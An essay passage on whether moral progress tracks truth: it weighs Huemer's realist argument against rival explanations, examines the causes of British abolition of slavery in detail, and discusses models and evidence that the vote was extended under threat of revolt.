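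Arvan thinks these theories have an advantage because they name specific mechanisms that historians and social scientists can look for. In David Gauthier's version, people bargain over scarce goods and can expect others to accept only fair terms. In Arvan's own version, people are deeply uncertain about their future, which makes it risky to break norms against theft or violence.

Many philosophers would object that this is a theory of prudence, not of morality. Arvan also allows that some tyrants and slaveholders may have benefited from oppression all their lives, which leaves it unclear whether they had any reason to stop. His realism supports nearly the same forecasts as the bargaining explanation, because both rely on oppressed people's power to make oppression harmful to their oppressors.

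Other realists hold that moral facts are themselves causes. Luco (2019), in *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*, identifies moral facts with natural facts about what impartially promotes wellbeing in a group facing a social dilemma, where everyone does worse if each person pursues only their own interest. If the injustice of a practice consists partly in the harm it does, injustice can cause protest through that harm. Arvan objects that facts about what helps a group do not by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. An antirealist can also accept this whole causal account without calling the harm a moral fact. History cannot settle that dispute, because both sides expect the same events.

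Leffler assumes that moral progress has happened and argues that Huemer's version of realism explains it badly. Huemer's account relies on moral facts that cause nothing and a special ability to intuit them, which are both puzzling and don't make progress easier to understand. Realists who tie moral facts to nature avoid this problem, as do philosophers who ground them in human attitudes. So even if people did come to see what is right, that would not show that Huemer's intuitionism is true.

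### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Agreement is evidence of truth only if people reached it in a way that responds to the truth. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) describes several other ways people come to agree. In a 1936 experiment, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. They saw very different movements at first, but their judgements converged when they had to describe what they saw to the group. Rulers can also produce agreement by rewarding it. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states paid a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert, and between the eighth and twelfth centuries Scandinavian nobles could gain wealth and security by becoming Christian.

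The religious examples are the most damaging to Huemer, because Islam and Christianity contradict each other and each won over whole regions. Convergence across many societies is therefore not a reliable sign of truth. Huemer could reply that liberal values spread further and more by persuasion, but Hassan insists that realists support this claim with historical evidence. They would need to show that arguments changed people's minds, and that people accepted those arguments because they were sound.

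Hassan goes too far, though, when he says that the mere possibility of other explanations undermines the argument. An inference to the best explanation can still be sound when a rival explanation is possible but unlikely. Hassan gives the example of Nietzsche's theory that oppressed people came to value equality out of resentment and a need for protection from the strong, without claiming that it is correct.

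### Hanson's wealth test

Robin Hanson's *Testing Moral Progress*, a response to Huemer's paper, tests the idea of moral learning by its predictions. If people know roughly what others around the world believe, they should learn from everyone's experience, not only their own. Moral learning could then explain changes in the world's average values, but not large differences between countries at any one time. Those differences follow national wealth. Since wealth must explain much of the pattern, Hanson sees no reason to explain the rest differently.

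Hanson does not see the absence of this link within countries as a problem, because wealth often has different effects within and between societies. For example, rich people save more than poor people in the same country, but rich countries do not save more than poor ones. Still, the absence means that wealth cannot affect values simply by making individuals comfortable. Schools, safety or mass media might explain the link between countries, and some of these could also help people think more clearly.

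The test is strong evidence against the view that moral learning alone explains how countries differ, but weak evidence against a mixed view in which wealth gives societies the means to learn. Hanson gives no figures in the post, and his case that wealth changes values, rather than the reverse, rests largely on an analogy with roads and televisions, which countries buy because they are rich. Surveys that follow the same countries over time can better test the direction of causation.

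Hanson also argues that rational learners should not show a steady trend. Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise their confidence in a claim should raise it today, so their confidence should move unpredictably. This is correct from the point of view of the learner, but not of an observer who knows the answer.

Suppose a person thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and then receives evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. Their confidence will move to 80% or 20%. Before the evidence arrives, they should expect their new confidence to average 50%, as Hanson says. But if the claim is true, the average will be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%. Confidence in true claims therefore tends to rise, so a steady trend is compatible with learning.

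Hanson's stronger objection is to the word "convergence". Opinions converge when they become less varied, and he doubts that values vary less now than they did thousands of years ago. If nearly every society once accepted slavery and nearly every society now rejects it, opinion has changed greatly without becoming more uniform. And if agreement alone were evidence of truth, the old consensus would have been evidence that slavery was acceptable. Sauer also denies that values converged, but because he thinks cultures have always shared their most basic values. On either view, we need to explain the direction of change rather than convergence.

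### Improvement without moral facts

Sauer thinks this direction is no accident, although he rejects moral realism. On his theory, each generation copies the norms and institutions of the last with small changes, and the changes that serve human interests are more likely to survive. People deliberately imitate neighbours who live better and move to places where they are treated better. As groups grow, they need terms on which strangers will cooperate. Norms that restrict people without benefiting anyone tend to die out.

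Institutions store the results, so nobody has to understand why they work. Sauer compares institutions to the way the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, and leave part of it to stand for two days before baking. Skipping a step would ruin the process, but the poisoning takes years to show, so people can't easily discover which steps matter and do better to copy the whole procedure.

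This theory assumes that people have interests and that some process favours the norms that serve them, but it doesn't require moral facts. Whether values improve by default is therefore a separate question from whether moral realism is true. Values could improve reliably even if there were no moral facts, and if there were, hardly anyone might notice them.

The process may be less dependable than Sauer thinks. In Cofnas's account, the spread of farming is a long-running counterexample. The average early farmer was probably worse off than a forager, yet farming societies took over almost everywhere because they could support more people and field armies. Growth did not make these societies more equal either. In a study of six historical empires, each tenfold increase in population came with another level of hierarchy.

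Sauer accepts that societies can get stuck on bad paths, and that improvement starts only once the right mechanisms are in place. But some of those mechanisms depend on people being free to leave, experiment or copy their neighbours, and rulers can prevent all of these. His theory therefore supports the weak form of default drift better than the strong one.

### Which premises survive

Huemer's historical premise is sound if it means only that many societies became more liberal over the last few centuries, with some long reversals. His further claim that the trend has run for millennia is doubtful, especially if foragers were as egalitarian as Cofnas says. The changes are consistent with one another, but they are fewer and less independent than Huemer's list suggests.

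The premise that every rival explanation requires a huge coincidence is false. Self-interest, imitation and links between reforms can explain much of the pattern without one, while Huemer's own explanation depends on an untested claim about who wins arguments. The trend is therefore weak evidence for moral realism. It does not refute realism, and people's ability to see what is right may still have been one of several causes.

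Realists could strengthen their case by testing the claim that reformers were generally less biased than their opponents. If they were, they should also have been ahead of their time on issues unrelated to their cause, including factual ones. A few famous examples would not be enough, because later generations remember the reformers whose views they share. A fair test would start with everyone who campaigned to change a society's norms in some period, including those who wanted to make them less liberal.

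Cofnas's side could test its explanation against the order in which groups gained rights. If self-interest was the main driver, groups should usually have won better treatment soon after they gained leverage, and groups without leverage should have waited longest. Empathy makes the explanation harder to test because it can account for almost any exception. Defenders would have to say in advance which groups they expect people to empathise with, such as those people live and work beside.

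## The abolition of slavery as a test of whether moral progress was inevitable

Writers on moral progress cite abolition more than any other reform, and historians have argued about its causes for eighty years. Huemer sees it as evidence that people came to see a moral truth. Some think industrial societies were bound to give up slavery, and others think abolition was luck. The argument is mostly about Britain, which was the leading slave-trading nation in the 1780s. Britain banned the trade in 1807, and by 1838 it had freed the people enslaved in its Caribbean colonies.

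### Old doubts and a new movement

People questioned slavery long before anyone campaigned against it. Roman jurists held that it was contrary to nature, though lawful by the custom of nations. In 1537 the Pope forbade the enslavement of Native Americans, but colonists ignored him. The Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas, horrified by what the colonists did, at first suggested bringing in Africans instead, because he believed that their captors had taken them in just wars. He later regretted this, but William MacAskill notes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that las Casas still accepted in theory that a just war could produce legitimate slaves. Rulers in China and India sometimes restricted slavery too, often to weaken their nobles.

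Enslaved people had obvious reasons to resist, and they ran away, founded free settlements in the backcountry and sometimes killed their owners. It is harder to explain why people who were neither slaves nor slaveholders organised to end slavery altogether. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that there were no such movements before the eighteenth century.

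The Quakers were the first community to turn against slavery. They were a Protestant group with no priests and no fixed creed, so nobody could silence dissenters by calling them unorthodox. In 1688 a few members in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest. Fifty years later Benjamin Lay, who had met starving slaves in Barbados, burst a bladder of fake blood at a Quaker meeting in New Jersey to shame the slaveholders there. Many Quakers owned slaves, and it took the group until the 1770s to expel members who would not give them up. They did so partly to revive a faith they feared had grown lax, since members could prove they were real Quakers by giving up their slaves.

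Location mattered too. In Pennsylvania and the colonies around it, slaves usually made up 5 to 10% of the population, so Quakers saw slavery first-hand but could reject it without overturning their society. In Barbados, which depended on sugar and slaves, some Quakers also dissented, but their neighbours quickly silenced them.

### Why the campaign came in the 1780s

Brown's central claim, developed in *Moral Capital* (2006), is that many people disapproved of slavery but few acted against it. He compares this to eating meat, which he does a lot even though he knows the arguments against it and finds them hard to answer. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he treats this gap between values and conduct as normal and tries to explain why anyone acted on their disapproval.

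His answer begins with the American Revolution. Colonists who resented British taxes could not rely on the rights of Englishmen, because the English constitution made Parliament sovereign, so they appealed to natural rights. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker who sent antislavery pamphlets throughout the colonies and England, asked why Africans did not have natural rights too. British writers mocked slaveholders who talked about liberty, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side meant to free anyone, but both now treated slavery as something people could be blamed for, where earlier generations had accepted it as normal. Because supporting slavery could now bring shame, people could look virtuous by opposing it.

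Opposing slavery required little sacrifice from people in Britain. In 1772, the court in Somerset's case ruled that a slaveholder could not ship a man out of England against his will. Many people concluded that English law did not recognise slavery at all, which let them condemn it as an American vice.

After Britain lost the American War of Independence, some of its elite began to ask what was wrong with the empire, and several groups took up antislavery partly because it served their other aims. Evangelicals hoped it would help make piety fashionable. Thomas Clarkson, a graduate in his twenties who wanted to make a name for himself, became the movement's tireless organiser. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown thinks that every abolitionist except perhaps Benezet had some other purpose that mattered as much or more, though he doesn't consider this insincere. He thinks ideals alone were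 not enough, and that ending slavery also had to feel "useful and beneficial to really important people".

### From the first petitions to emancipation

In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society to abolish the slave trade. They did not campaign against slavery itself, which they expected to decline once the supply of captives stopped. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) reports that the next year Manchester sent Parliament a petition with 11,000 signatures, equal to a fifth of the town's population. The London agent for Jaamaica's planters was amazed that the petitioners did not complain of any harm to themselves.

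The campaign then stalled, as revolution in France and its colonies led British conservatives to associate reform with bloodshed. In 1791 enslaved people rose in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony. By 1804 they had outlasted Spanish and British armies, beaten a French one and founded Haiti. The abolitionists got their chance in 1806, when the prime minister, William Pitt, died and the new ministry, which lasted about a year, happened to include several old opponents of the slave trade. It first stopped British traders from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies, which it could defend as a blow against France in wartime. Parliament then banned the British slave trade entirely in 1807.

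Slavery did not die out on its own, and planters obstructed every attempt to make it less harsh. In 1823 abolitionists began to press for gradual emancipation, and by about 1830 they were pressing for it to be immediate. At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans stopped work and demanded wages. The strike became a revolt, and the authorities killed or executed more than 500 people. Many in Britain concluded that keeping slavery would mean more bloodshed. MacAskill accepts that the Haitian Revolution, an 1823 rising in Demerara and the Jamaican revolt all advanced abolition in Britain.

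The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote and weakened the politicians who had protected the planters for decades. Nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in 1833, the historian David Brion Davis recounted in The New York Review of Books in 1988, and Parliament passed an emancipation law that year. The law gave slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, but no money to the enslaved. It also bound the enslaved to work for their former owners as "apprentices", an arrangement that lasted until 1838.

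### Whether slavery had stopped paying

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that slavery had helped to finance the Industrial Revolution and that British capitalists abandoned it when it no longer served their interests. He thought the Caribbean colonies declined permanently after American independence, with exhausted soil, indebted planters, and more sugar than their protected British market could absorb. He wrote that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation". If Williams was right, we can infer little about anyone's values from abolition.

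Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that public pressure forced Parliament to damage a thriving business. His trade statistics, which Davis summarises, show no decline before Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. The value of trade between Britain and its Caribbean colonies rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of all British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century, and its long fall began well after the ban.

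David Eltis later added evidence on output and prices. In the first years of the nineteenth century, the British colonies grew more than half the sugar that the North Atlantic nations consumed, and Jamaica exported five times as much coffee as Cuba and Rio de Janeiro combined. British sugar consumption rose 80% between 1785 and 1805 even though the price was rising. The price of a slave on the African coast stayed fairly low and stable through the first six decades of the century, while in the American plantation societies it kept rising. Planters would not have kept paying more for workers who lost them money. The ban on the slave trade then left good land short of labour. By 1834 the enslaved population had fallen 10.8% in Jamaica and 25.3% in the newer sugar colonies.

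Drescher's case has weak points. The boom of the 1790s owed a good deal to the revolution in Haiti, which ruined Britain's biggest competitor. *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003), an article by the historian David Ryden, sets out the dispute between those who think falling profits led to the 1807 ban and those who deny that the planters were in trouble at all. In a later book, Ryden argued that the sugar economy faltered after 1799 and that this made the difference. A sugar glut may well explain why one vote succeeded when earlier ones had failed. But Brown knows of no case in the Americas in which slaveholders themselves gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

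Abolition was a real economic sacrifice for Britain. Figueroa and Fouka cite an estimate that it cost nearly 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, including the cost of suppressing other countries' slave trades. However, the cost was spread thinly. The slaveholders, who had the most to lose, received compensation, while the typical petitioner faced more expensive sugar and slightly higher taxes. Many abolitionists did not expect even that, because they believed free workers would outproduce slaves. The planters predicted the opposite and, at least for sugar, were largely right. So abolition is good evidence that a great many people will accept a small cost for the sake of strangers, but much weaker evidence that a society will give up something it depends on. The American South, which did depend on slavery, fought a war to keep it.

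### Factories, wages and the sense of responsibility

Even if slavery was still profitable, it is unlikely to be pure chance that abolition and the Industrial Revolution came to the same country at the same time. Figueroa and Fouka looked for a connection in about 12,000 petitions that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. Industrial towns might differ from others in many ways, so they used geography to isolate the effect of industry. Parishes that had coal deposits, or had water mills in the fifteenth century, were likely to industrialise more as British industry grew. Those parishes also increased their petitioning against slavery.

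In Parliament, members with manufacturing interests favoured lower compensation for slaveholders and better terms for apprentices. Only one of them had a link to a plantation, compared with 30% of members with merchant interests. But self-interest doesn't fully explain the pattern, since titled members were no keener on abolition than merchants, even though only 7% of them had such links. Manufacturers also talked about harm and fairness more than other members did, including in debates unrelated to slavery.

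The industrial parishes also petitioned for parliamentary reform and for the rights of religious minorities, which gives some support to Huemer's idea that reformers saw moral questions more clearly in general. But Brown points out that nearly all European abolitionists believed in racial inferiority, and that few of them asked enslaved people what they wanted. The petitions also show only where support was strongest once a campaign existed, not whether manufacturers would have started one.

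Eltis suggests that wages changed how employers thought about force. For much of the eighteenth century, respectable opinion held that the poor worked only under compulsion, and the philosopher Francis Hutcheson was among those who proposed enslaving beggars. Later in the century, more workers were willing to work for wages because they wanted sugar, tobacco and cotton cloth, the very goods that slaves produced. Employers found that they needed less coercion, and slavery began to look backward as well as cruel. Davis thinks this belief in free labour helps to explain why conservative statesmen went along with abolition.

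Thomas Haskell proposed a different link in *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility* (1985). He noted that most people know strangers are starving somewhere and could sell their belongings and go to help, but do not feel like killers for staying at home. According to Haskell, we feel responsible for a distant evil only when we know a way to stop it that is ordinary enough that failing to use it looks like a choice. He argued that markets widened the range of such choices. A merchant who signed contracts with strangers had to keep promises, plan years ahead and think about the remote effects of his actions. People with these habits could come to see buying sugar as connecting them to a plantation, and a petition or boycott as an obvious response.

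Haskell's theory fits the Quakers, many of whom were successful merchants. It fits the Dutch less well, since they were at least as commercial as the British but freed the slaves in their Caribbean colonies only in 1863, without a comparable popular campaign. The slave trade also depended on long-distance contracts and careful planning. Taking part in markets may have made a wider sense of responsibility possible, but it also made people better at running overseas plantations.

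### How unlikely abolition was

Brown told 80,000 Hours that, given the state of the world in the eighteenth century, abolition was "very unlikely". He thinks this was mostly because a movement was unlikely to start. Once one existed, it could keep lobbying for decades until a friendly ministry took office or Parliament was reformed. He also thinks that after the American Revolution nobody could have gone back to treating slavery as a fact of life for which no one was to blame.

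He was more cautious with Asterisk, saying that modernisation did not guarantee today's global consensus against slavery, but not that the consensus was unlikely. He thought Massachusetts might have banned slavery even without the Revolution, and that Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six.

MacAskill uses Brown's work to argue that moral progress is fragile. He asks whether abolition was like electricity, which people were more or less bound to adopt once they had the idea, or like neckties, which spread across the world but might easily never have caught on. He doesn't choose firmly, but he wants readers to take seriously the possibility of a modern world with legal slavery. One reason is that liberal societies can tolerate contradictions for a very long time. For example, the United States drafted men to fight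 in Vietnam, and its constitution still permits forced labour as a punishment for crime. Another reason is that the American Revolution removed from the British Empire a large group of slaveholders who would have made the planters' lobby in London much stronger.

The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Brown emphasises how contingent the moment was, while MacAskill emphasises how contingent activists' choices were. This difference affects the forecast because, if Britain's loss of America created an opening that several groups were ready to use, removing one activist would probably have changed little.

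In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) complains that MacAskill credits moral pioneers and neglects the roles of revolution, war and payments to slaveholders in ending slavery. MacAskill's book mentions Haiti without explaining what happened there, and Schliesser cannot recall any mention of the American Civil War, which freed about four million people. He adds that MacAskill leaves out earlier and non-Quaker critics of slavery, including Adam Smith and Thomas Tryon, whom the Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay admired.

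MacAskill's defence is that he was looking for the surprising parts of the story, and slave resistance is not surprising. This is a reasonable way to choose what to explain, but it is a poor way to estimate how likely abolition was. If resistance was predictable, it made abolition more likely, as did every additional source of antislavery thought.

### Whether other abolitions were independent of Britain's

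If abolition was inevitable, 80,000 Hours reasons, we should find several independent movements, so that another could have succeeded if one failed. At first sight there were several within a few decades:

| Abolition | Date | Connection with the British campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont, Pennsylvania, Massachusetts | 1777 to 1783 | Came first, but grew out of the same revolution and, in Pennsylvania, the same Quaker activism |
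| Danish slave trade | Decree of 1792 | Ministers expected Britain to ban its own trade soon |
| French colonies | 1794, reversed in 1802 | Campaigners in Paris copied those in London, but the revolt in Saint-Domingue forced the decision |
| Haiti | 1793 to 1804 | None: the rebels fought British troops who were defending slavery |

Haiti is a clear exception to Brown's claim to Asterisk that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Its people freed themselves while Britain was still the largest slave trader in the world, partly by defeating the British army. But slaves had revolted for thousands of years, and no earlier revolt had ended slavery across a whole country. This one succeeded in part because the French Revolution had divided the colony's rulers. Haiti is strong evidence for the bargaining explanation but little evidence about whether free people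 would ever have given up slavery by choice.

The northern American states are better evidence on that point, because free citizens there acted before Clarkson wrote about the subject. But the test requires campaigns with independent causes, and Benezet's pamphlets and the quarrel over American independence helped cause both the American and British campaigns. A peaceful settlement between Britain and its colonies in the 1770s might therefore have prevented both. Most later abolitions are even weaker evidence, because Britain was by then using its navy and treaties to press other countries to act.

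### Whether arguments changed people's minds

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015) that moral reasoning did little to end American slavery. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Slaveholders accepted these principles but disputed how they applied. Someone asked to imagine being a slave could answer that he would then want a kind master. Anderson's explanation is that power biases moral thinking, so people at the top of a hierarchy will find a way to reconcile almost any principle with their position.

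Elizabeth Anderson thinks practice corrects this bias better than argument does. When enslaved people escape, petition, sue or rebel, they make it harder for others to see them as people without claims. Societies also learn from what she calls experiments in living, trying a new arrangement and judging the results. The Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) compares this approach to scientific inquiry. One of Anderson's examples, retold in the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, is the slave trader John Newton. He was deeply religious but had no scruples about his work, and came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade.

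Clarkson is an awkward case for Anderson. In 1785 he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was right to enslave people against their will. He read up on the subject to win the prize, won it, and could not stop thinking about what he had written. This looks very much like someone reasoning his way to a moral conclusion. But Clarkson owned no slaves, and Anderson's evidence comes mainly from a country where slaveholders were powerful. The safest conclusion is that arguments work badly on people with a large stake in rejecting them. In Britain, most of the people the arguments had to persuade had no such stake.

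Experiments in living can be as hard to interpret as principles. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after emancipation, where freed people helped to define what freedom meant by fighting over the terms of their work. In Jamaica, many left the plantations rather than accept the old discipline, and sugar production fell. Planters took this as proof that free labour had failed, although it was working well for families who grew food on their own land.

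Anderson's remedy is to let everyone affected take part in designing and judging the experiment. That is surely fairer, but anyone who adopts this rule has already accepted that the freed people's judgement counts, which is what their former owners denied. Contention can also change policy without changing people's moral views. A member of Parliament who voted for emancipation because he feared another Jamaican revolt may have learned nothing about whether slavery was just.

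### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Historians have at least three ways to investigate whether abolition was inevitable. They can imagine that one small event went differently, for example that Clarkson did not survive, and ask whether anyone else was ready to take his place. They can compare places that shared some causes but not others, as Brown does with the Quakers of Pennsylvania and Barbados. They can also go back to an earlier date and ask what a well-informed observer would have predicted. Brown finds nothing in the world of 1750 that pointed to abolition by 1850. This method is a good protection against hindsight, but it doesn't show that abolition happened by chance. An observer in 1750 would not have predicted railways either, and few people think railways came about by chance.

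The more serious problem is that a lasting movement of free people against slavery arose only once, if we count the British and American campaigns together. If it had failed, the chance of another taking its place would have depended on how often such movements arise, and we can infer very little about that from a single case.

As a rough illustration, 5,000 years of slavery is 200 generations of 25 years. One abolition movement in 200 generations is a rate of 0.5% per generation, which gives a chance of about 4% that another would have arisen in the following 200 years (1 − 0.995⁸). But perhaps such a movement was possible only in a society with cheap printing, widespread literacy and a parliament that received petitions. If only four generations had lived under those conditions, the rate would be 25% and the chance 90% (1 − 0.75⁸). Both calculations use the same single event and differ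 only in which societies they assume could have produced a movement, which historians disagree about.

Whether abolition was inevitable also depends on the time span. It could have been likely to happen eventually even if it was unlikely in any particular generation.

The case that slavery would have been abolished without the British campaign is stronger than Brown allows. Haiti showed that slaves could win, and they would probably have become harder to control as news and weapons spread. Voters who owned no slaves had reason to resent those who did, and Brown himself thinks an economic argument should look to this widening of politics. The argument from mechanisation is less convincing. Machines did not pick most of the South's cotton until after the Second World War, and slaves have also been used as servants, soldiers and officials, and above all for sexual exploitation. Industrial states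 can also use coercion on a huge scale, as Nazi and Soviet forced labour showed. Some industrial countries would probably have outlawed slavery by now without the British campaign, but it is much less certain that every country would have.

Brown makes a strong case that abolition could have come much later, with slavery lasting well into the twentieth century. People at the time would not have found this absurd. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the cause in Parliament, would reportedly have been satisfied with abolition within seventy years. Even with British pressure, Saudi Arabia kept slavery legal until 1962 and Mauritania until 1980. In the British colonies alone, even a delay of two generations would have meant that most of the nearly 800,000 people freed in the 1830s spent their whole lives in slavery.

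British abolition had several causes. Conscience started the campaign and kept it going through years of defeat. Rivalry with America gave it an audience, manufacturers gave it support, and compensation bought off the slave owners. Moral doubts about slavery had existed for some two thousand years without leading to such a campaign or to abolition, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of default drift. Truth-tracking may still explain why the petitioners wanted abolition, but it does much less to explain why Parliament granted it in 1833, after a revolt in Jamaica and a Reform Act that had passed amid riots in Britain over the right to vote.

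## Voting rights as concessions to excluded groups

The Reform Act of 1832, which helped to end slavery in Britain's colonies, was also an early step towards votes for all British adults. The reform is puzzling because the people who passed it chose to share their power, although many of the rich expected poorer voters to tax them. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution and could offer nothing else that the poor would believe. If they are right, the spread of voting improved institutions but is weak evidence that anyone's moral views had improved.

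### Why promises were not enough

In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. Each period goes as follows:

1. Everyone learns whether the poor are able to revolt. Usually they are not, because revolt takes organisation and a favourable moment, such as a slump or a lost war.
2. The rich decide whether to give the poor the vote. If they refuse, they set the tax rate themselves and can share out the revenue.
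3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth, and the rich lose everything.
4. If the poor have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax rate, now and in every later period.

When revolt is possible, the rich are willing to pay the poor to stay quiet, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger passes. The rich can't solve this with one very large payment, because people move their property out of the taxed economy when taxes go above a certain rate.

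Giving the poor the vote makes the promise of future redistribution believable because the poor can then decide taxes. It also costs the rich more than occasional payments do, so they extend the vote only when payments would fail to prevent a revolt.

### A simplified example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest possible transfer is worth 10 to the poor in each period. The discount factor is 0.9, so people value a gain next period at 90% of the same gain now. Revolt is possible in a fifth of periods, including this one.

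If the rich pay only under threat, the poor get 10 now and an average of 2 in each later period. Those later payments are worth 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or 18 today, so the whole promise is worth 28. The vote brings 10 in every period, which is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9), or 100. If a revolt is worth 60 to the poor after accounting for the destruction, they will turn down the promise but accept the vote.

Other assumptions give different results:

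| How often revolt is possible | Value of a revolt | Value of the promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of periods | 60 | 28 | The rich extend the vote |
| A fifth of periods | 20 | 28 | The rich pay while the danger lasts |
| Every period | 60 | 100 | The rich keep paying and keep power |
| A fifth of periods | 120 | 28 | The poor revolt, even if offered the vote |
| A fifth of periods | 0 | 28 | The rich concede nothing |

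If revolt is always possible, the rich don't need to give the poor the vote, because they can never safely stop paying them. If a revolt is worth 60 to the poor, a promise of payments is enough to prevent it once revolt is possible in five-ninths of periods, because the promise is then worth 10 + 90 × 5/9, or 60. If a revolt is worth nothing, the poor get nothing, however unjust their position.

The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back. If there were instead a 10% chance in each period that the rich would abolish it for good, the vote would be worth only 10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 53, too little to prevent a revolt worth 60. Acemoglu and Robinson defend their assumption by saying that voters are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. Yet a French law of 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men who had gained it through the revolution of 1848, and the racial restrictions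 of the late nineteenth century show that such losses can last for generations.

### How well the model fits European history

Acemoglu and Robinson predict that a well-organised working class may be less likely to get the vote, because the threat it poses is more constant. They apply this to Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced social insurance, and full democracy came only in 1919. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended voting rights earlier.

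Germany fits the model less neatly than it seems to, because men over 25 could vote in national elections there from the 1870s, when many British men still could not. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that landlords controlled how rural people voted and that the parliament could not appoint ministers. This is a fair answer, since a vote without power over taxes would not reassure the poor. But it also means that the number of people who could vote is an imperfect measure of the power over taxes that matters in the model.

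The changes that followed voting reform fit the concession explanation better. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. In Sweden, redistribution began only after democratisation around 1920. Growing wealth could also explain some of these changes, especially the rise in schooling.

Politicians also talked openly about revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the British reform bill in 1831, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Such statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a reformer who has to win over frightened landowners will stress the danger whatever his reasons are. Statistical tests can show whether people who saw more unrest were more willing to support reform.

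### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, found a good setting for such a test in England's Swing riots. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began to smash threshing machines, burn haystacks and demand money from farmers. The unrest spread across southern and eastern England, accompanied by threatening letters signed by an imaginary Captain Swing. There were 2,818 recorded riots by the spring of 1831.

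England held general elections just before and just after the riots peaked. The second election was in effect a referendum on the reform bill, which the Whig party and a few Radicals supported and most Tories opposed. At most 3% of the population could vote, so the results show how people who already had power reacted. The average share of seats won by Whigs and Radicals rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831.

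Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and tested whether reformers did better where there were more riots. They controlled for earlier election results, patronage, occupations and other local conditions. They also matched constituencies that had seen two or more riots with similar ones that had seen one or none.

Finally, they used the fact that the riots spread along roads from the village of Sevenoaks. Travelling time from Sevenoaks helps to predict how many riots a place had, and it is less likely than the riots themselves to reflect local politics. The three methods agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size:

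| Method | Comparison | Estimated gain for reformers |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with controls | Quarter of constituencies with most riots against quarter with fewest | 5 points |
| Matching | Two or more riots against one or none | About 14 points |
| Travelling time from Sevenoaks | Quarter with most riots against quarter with fewest | 28 points |

The riots did not predict where reformers had done well in 1826 or 1830, and riots more than 50 kilometres away made no clear difference. Both results suggest that the riots themselves changed votes. The largest estimate is the least secure, because places near Sevenoaks also shared other features, such as being close to London. Aidt and Franck control for links to London, but once they add latitude and longitude, travelling time to Sevenoaks no longer predicts the number of riots well.

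This is strong evidence that fear mattered, but the episode doesn't match the model closely. The rioters were landless labourers who had not clearly demanded the vote and did not get it. The Act gave the vote mainly to better-off householders and tenants, and raised the electorate from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, such a partial reform achieves nothing, because the poor still can't set taxes. Aidt and Franck suggest that existing voters feared an alliance between rioters and middle-class radicals, and hoped to prevent it by satisfying the middle class.

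Aidt and Franck say that the 1832 Reform Bill had to clear five hurdles, and that the threat of revolt explains its success at only one of them. The Whig leaders wanted reform before the riots, partly from conviction and partly because they expected the new voters to support them. Aidt and Franck think Parliament would almost certainly have reformed itself eventually without the riots, though not in 1832.

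An earlier draft, also called *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, included a result that complicates this account. In March 1831, before the election, the House of Commons had approved the bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck studied the 461 English members who voted, all elected before the worst of the riots. Members from counties with more peaceful meetings, petitions and demonstrations were more likely to support the bill, but members from counties with many Swing riots were not.

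The majority was one vote, so even a small effect of orderly protest could have decided the result. The protests may have persuaded members, warned them about the next election, or been more common where people already favoured reform. We can't tell from the draft which explanation is right, and only persuasion would be much evidence that moral change tracks the truth.

### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

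To see whether threats mattered beyond a single English election, Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked at how European governments responded to revolutions abroad between 1820 and 1938. A revolution in a neighboring country can inspire people at home to revolt and convince their rulers that a revolt might succeed. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king followed the news of uprisings across central Europe and promised reform to a crowd outside his palace before an uprising could start in Denmark.

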